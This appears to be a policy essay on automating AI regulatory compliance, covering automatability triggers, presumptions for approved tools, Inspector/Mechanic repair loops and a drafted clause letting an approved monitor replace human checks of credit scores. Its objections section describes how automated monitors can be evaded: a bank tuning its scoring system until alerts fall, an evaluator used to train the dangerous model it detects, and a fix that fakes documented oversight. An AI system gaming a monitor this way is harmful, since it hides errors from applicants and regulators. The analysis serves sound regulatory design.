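The trade depends on an "automatability trigger", a provision that delays a rule until software can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply enough. The paper's example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of a dangerous AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation. The bill covers a model if its training used more than [$10 million] of computing power and it would help somebody without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Compared with having only the internet, the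 model must raise that person's chance of success by [50%] or cut the cost by [50%]. Human experts now do most of the testing for this by hand, which small companies may be unable to afford.

Under the sample trigger, the Act takes effect [one month] after the [Secretary of Commerce] determines that an automated system exists that meets four conditions:

- It can tell whether the Act covers a given model.
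- It wrongly flags at most [1%] of the models outside the Act and misses at most [1%] of those inside it.
- Every firm subject to the Act can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for no more than [$10,000] per evaluation.
- It produces a summary of its analysis that people can easily interpret and review further.

The brackets mark details that a legislature could change. Even with error limits that look strict, half of the tool's flags could be wrong if the Act covers few of the models that firms test. For example, if firms test 1,000 models and the Act covers 10, the tool would probably find all 10 but could also flag about 10 of the other 990. A person who reads the summaries could catch some of those mistakes.

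The limit on misses would also be hard to verify. A tool would have to recognise about 300 dangerous models without a miss before a tester could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 1 percent, and there may never be that many dangerous models to test it on.

Thresholds based on computing power are meant to confine compliance costs to firms that can afford them, whereas a trigger caps the cost for every firm. The main danger is that the rule will take effect too late. O'Keefe and Frazier reply in Lawfare that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. A specialised biology model might be an exception. They also admit that their sample text doesn't require the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay it. A legislature could add a deadline, but it would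 have to guess a date, which the trigger was meant to avoid.

Triggers do not suit human-oversight rules because they determine when a duty begins, not who may perform it. Suppose a legislature required a person to review every loan refusal once such a review costs less than €1. Better software could make the reviewer faster but could not replace her, so the cost might never fall below €1 and the rule might never take effect. A trigger would work better for a duty to check every score for errors by any effective means.

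### A presumption for firms that use approved tools

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that if regulators can identify tools good enough for a trigger, they could also favour firms that use them properly. Regulators might inspect those firms less often or less intrusively. In enforcement cases, the law might presume that a firm complied while using an approved tool, unless the regulator proves otherwise. A statute could even treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims.

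The last option would be the riskiest for the bank's customers. Under a rebuttable presumption, a regulator could still show that the monitor overlooked every applicant with two jobs. If proper use of the monitor were conclusive, an applicant suing for negligence would lose even with that evidence.

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to a firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it to produce a false finding of compliance. Regulators would also need to be confident that the tool achieves the desired results in practice. The paper compares the presumption to the EU AI Act's codes of practice, which companies can rely on to demonstrate compliance. The presumption also resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that a firm gains it by using an approved product rather than by following a standard.

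The paper accepts that some compliance tasks may require human input, such as testing in which people attack an AI system by hand to find its weaknesses. Its proposal therefore does not treat AI review as human oversight. An approved tool could collect the bank's training records, count how often reviewers reverse a score and report the figures. The presumption might then spare the bank from proving that its staff can intervene, but a regulator could rebut it by showing that no employee has the power to reverse a score.

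### How much compliance work can software do?

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects AI to make compliance so cheap that its cost will no longer be a serious objection to most regulation. He goes through the AI Act and argues that software can do at least part of every burdensome task it imposes.

Ohm's forecast covers only the "compliance burden", by which he means work such as interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing documents. He excludes the changes that a rule makes to how a company behaves or organises itself. If a law makes the bank employ 31 people to review refusals, their salaries are arguably the cost of such a change, and the bank would still have to pay them even if Ohm is right about paperwork. He also writes that rules requiring people to work with one another, such as scrutiny by a board or an oversight committee,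 "cannot be fully automated, by definition".

O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be higher than Ohm does. They also point out that a forecast of near-zero costs gives little guidance on what to require before costs fall that far.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating repairs as well as checks. An "Inspector" examines an AI system and reports any breach of the rules, and a "Mechanic" tries to fix the breach by changing the system's code, data, models or documents. They repeat this cycle until the Inspector finds no breach. If the cycle stops making progress, the software that runs them might pause the AI system.

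The most serious mistake in this design is a false finding of compliance, because the Mechanic then doesn't fix the defect. Marino and Lane propose measuring such mistakes with a benchmark of complete "snapshots" of AI systems, some compliant and others with breaches labelled by human experts. They also suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic.

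Marino and Lane conclude that algorithms, not human oversight, will ultimately govern legal compliance. But in their own example of the AI Act, the Inspector has to examine a system's arrangements for human oversight under Article 14. If it found that nobody at the bank could reverse a score, the Mechanic could add an override button, but it could not hire an employee or give her authority. It could insert a name into the documentation, which might pass a careless inspection and leave the bank in breach. They acknowledge that critics count human oversight among the unsolved problems of complying with the Act, and that real grey areas in the law would threaten their approach. The meaning of "effective" oversight is surely one such grey area.

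### An illustrative deeming clause

None of these authors drafts a rule that would let an AI system's review count as the review a human-oversight law requires. The following clause illustrates what such a rule might contain. It assumes a law that requires a natural person to check every credit score, and its bracketed figures are placeholders.

*The requirement that a natural person check each credit score counts as met while the lender uses an approved monitor, if all of these conditions hold:*

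1. *Functions covered. The monitor replaces the person only in detecting errors of fact or calculation and holding back the affected scores. All other duties of human oversight continue.*
2. *Performance. In tests on the lender's own applications, the monitor misses no more wrong scores, and holds back no more correct ones, than trained reviewers who spend [ten minutes] on each file.*
3. *Independence. Nobody who develops the scoring system or answers for lending targets controls the monitor. The monitor catches at least [80%] of a sample of the scoring system's own past errors.*
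4. *Approving authority. [The financial regulator] has tested and approved the monitor for use with this version of the scoring system, for at most [12 months].*
5. *Responsible person. A named senior officer, with the power and resources to stop both systems, certifies every [six months] after reasonable inquiry that these conditions hold.*
6. *Human review. The lender tells each refused applicant that no person checked the score. If the applicant asks, a trained employee who can reverse the refusal examines the case afresh within [five] working days.*
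7. *Withdrawal. The authority may suspend approval if it suspects that a condition no longer holds, and must withdraw approval if it confirms this or finds that the lender manipulated the monitor. From then on, the lender may refuse an application only after a trained employee has reviewed it.*

The clause covers only errors of fact and calculation because experts can agree on whether the bank misread a payslip. It leaves out discrimination, which the bank's monitor also looks for, because definitions of fairness conflict. It also leaves out hearing applicants and explaining decisions, because a test of accuracy cannot measure them. The word "while", as in Article 34 bis of the road-traffic convention, means that the clause protects the bank only when the monitor is running.

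The error limit here depends on how well people do the same job, unlike the fixed limits in O'Keefe and Frazier's sample. If good reviewers miss 25 of 100 wrong scores, a 1 percent limit would hold software to a far stricter standard than people. The reviewers get [ten minutes] a file so that the monitor has to match careful people. False alarms count against the monitor so that it cannot pass by holding back almost everything.

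A monitor from another company can still share the scoring system's blind spots, so the clause also requires the monitor's independence to be tested on errors the scoring system has made. The sample of errors cannot come only from the monitor's own alerts, because the monitor would then be sure to do well.

The bank saves money if the monitor passes, so an outside authority has to decide whether it does. That authority needs access to the systems and the power to stop them, which regulators do not always have. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop systems among the gaps.

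The named officer gives the regulator someone to question, but she also needs the resources to do her job. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable rule for developers. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

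Human review is meant for applicants whose files are accurate but incomplete, such as a woman who starts a better-paid job next month. The lender has to tell her that no person checked her score, because otherwise she would have little reason to ask for a review. This condition also reflects the CJEU's view that a law authorising automated decisions must preserve a right to human intervention.

The authority can suspend approval on suspicion because proof could take months, and the monitor would check 10,000 applications a day during that time. The rule on refusals protects applicants in the meantime and still lets the bank lend.

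### Four objections to the clause

A bank could adjust its scoring system until the approved monitor stopped raising alerts. O'Keefe and Frazier describe an extreme version of this risk, in which someone uses their pathogen evaluator as a training signal to build the kind of model it is supposed to detect. The bank might do something similar unintentionally, since its engineers would treat fewer alerts as progress.

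Suppose the scoring system makes 100 errors a day, and at first the monitor catches 80 of them. After a year of adjustments, the system still makes 100 errors a day, but the monitor catches only 30. The number of errors in the bank's daily report has fallen from 80 to 30, while the number that get through has risen from 20 to 70.

The best reply is to have people read a random sample of the files the monitor passes. In 1,000 of these files, they would expect to find about 2 errors before the adjustments and about 7 after them. At ten minutes a file, reading them would take one reviewer about a month. The authority should also keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly. The bank would still learn something from each alert, but it needs that information to correct real mistakes.

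If most lenders bought their monitors from the same two or three vendors, one flaw could affect a whole market. For example, a foster carer might apply to three lenders whose scoring systems all fail to count her allowance as income. If each lender's monitor misses one in ten such errors, and the misses are unrelated, all three lenders will wrongly refuse her one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but this rises to one time in ten if the monitors all miss the same errors.

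O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving tools only when several vendors qualify, but their concern is price rather than shared flaws. The authority would do better to run every approved monitor on the same cases and refuse approval to any that merely repeats a known flaw. A shared flaw is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the authority can order every lender to fix it at once. Until then, the foster carer is protected only if she uses her right to human review.

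Approval may also lag behind the technology. If the bank updates its scoring system every month and each approval takes six months, it will either use an outdated system or repeatedly lose the legal protection that approval provides. Automating the retesting would partly solve this. An authority with a standing set of test cases, like the benchmark that Marino and Lane propose, could rerun most tests overnight and investigate only the results that had changed. Where that is not enough, the bank can have its staff check scores until the approval arrives. This is expensive, but the alternative is to rely on the old system's test results as evidence that the new one works. Urgent security repairs probably need an exception, with extra human checks while the authority tests them.

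The hardest objection to answer is that people will lose the skill to step in. If the bank's employees stop reviewing files, in a few years none of them may know how to recognize a suspicious one. The clause gives a few of them regular practice. If 2 percent of the bank's 1,500 daily refusals led to a request for human review, staff would examine 30 cases a day, which would take about five hours. They would also read the random samples, and the bank could test them with planted errors.

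That would preserve the skill, but three reviewers could handle only 144 refusals a day. If the authority suspended the monitor, most of the doubtful applicants would have to wait. The best available reply is that waiting is usually less harmful than a wrongful refusal, and that the threat of a backlog gives the bank a strong reason to keep its monitor in order. This reply fails where delay is dangerous, as with urgent medical care, and there the clause would have to require a full reserve of trained people.

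### The European advisers' call for human oversight

The Commission's own advisers have taken a different direction from these proposals. On 16 November 2026, its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and European Group on Ethics issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk uses of AI develop faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also advise against weakening existing legislation.

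Both the advisers' recommendations and the automation proposals call for someone other than the developer to be able to evaluate AI systems. But the advisers ask for both testing and human oversight, whereas the illustrative clause accepts good test results in place of one kind of human oversight. Since credit scoring is high-risk under EU law, the clause would be hard to reconcile with their advice, although that advice does not bind the legislature.

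According to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the American nonprofit DG Humana, the advisers it discusses call for "meaningful human oversight". DG Humana asks whose agency this promise protects, and imagines a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants. She has 12 seconds for each name and cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot speak to her.

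An applicant who could get a fresh ten-minute review under the clause might be better off than one on the clerk's list. But most refused applicants would probably never ask, so no person would consider their cases for even 12 seconds. The advisers' concern about decisions that are hard to reverse suggests a limit on any such clause. The bank can reconsider a refused loan within five days, but an insurer cannot undo the harm from a treatment that came too late.

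Other official calls for human control are too general to establish whether automated oversight can count as compliance. The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A bank could claim to meet that principle with one officer who can switch the monitor off, while a critic could insist that a person review every refusal.
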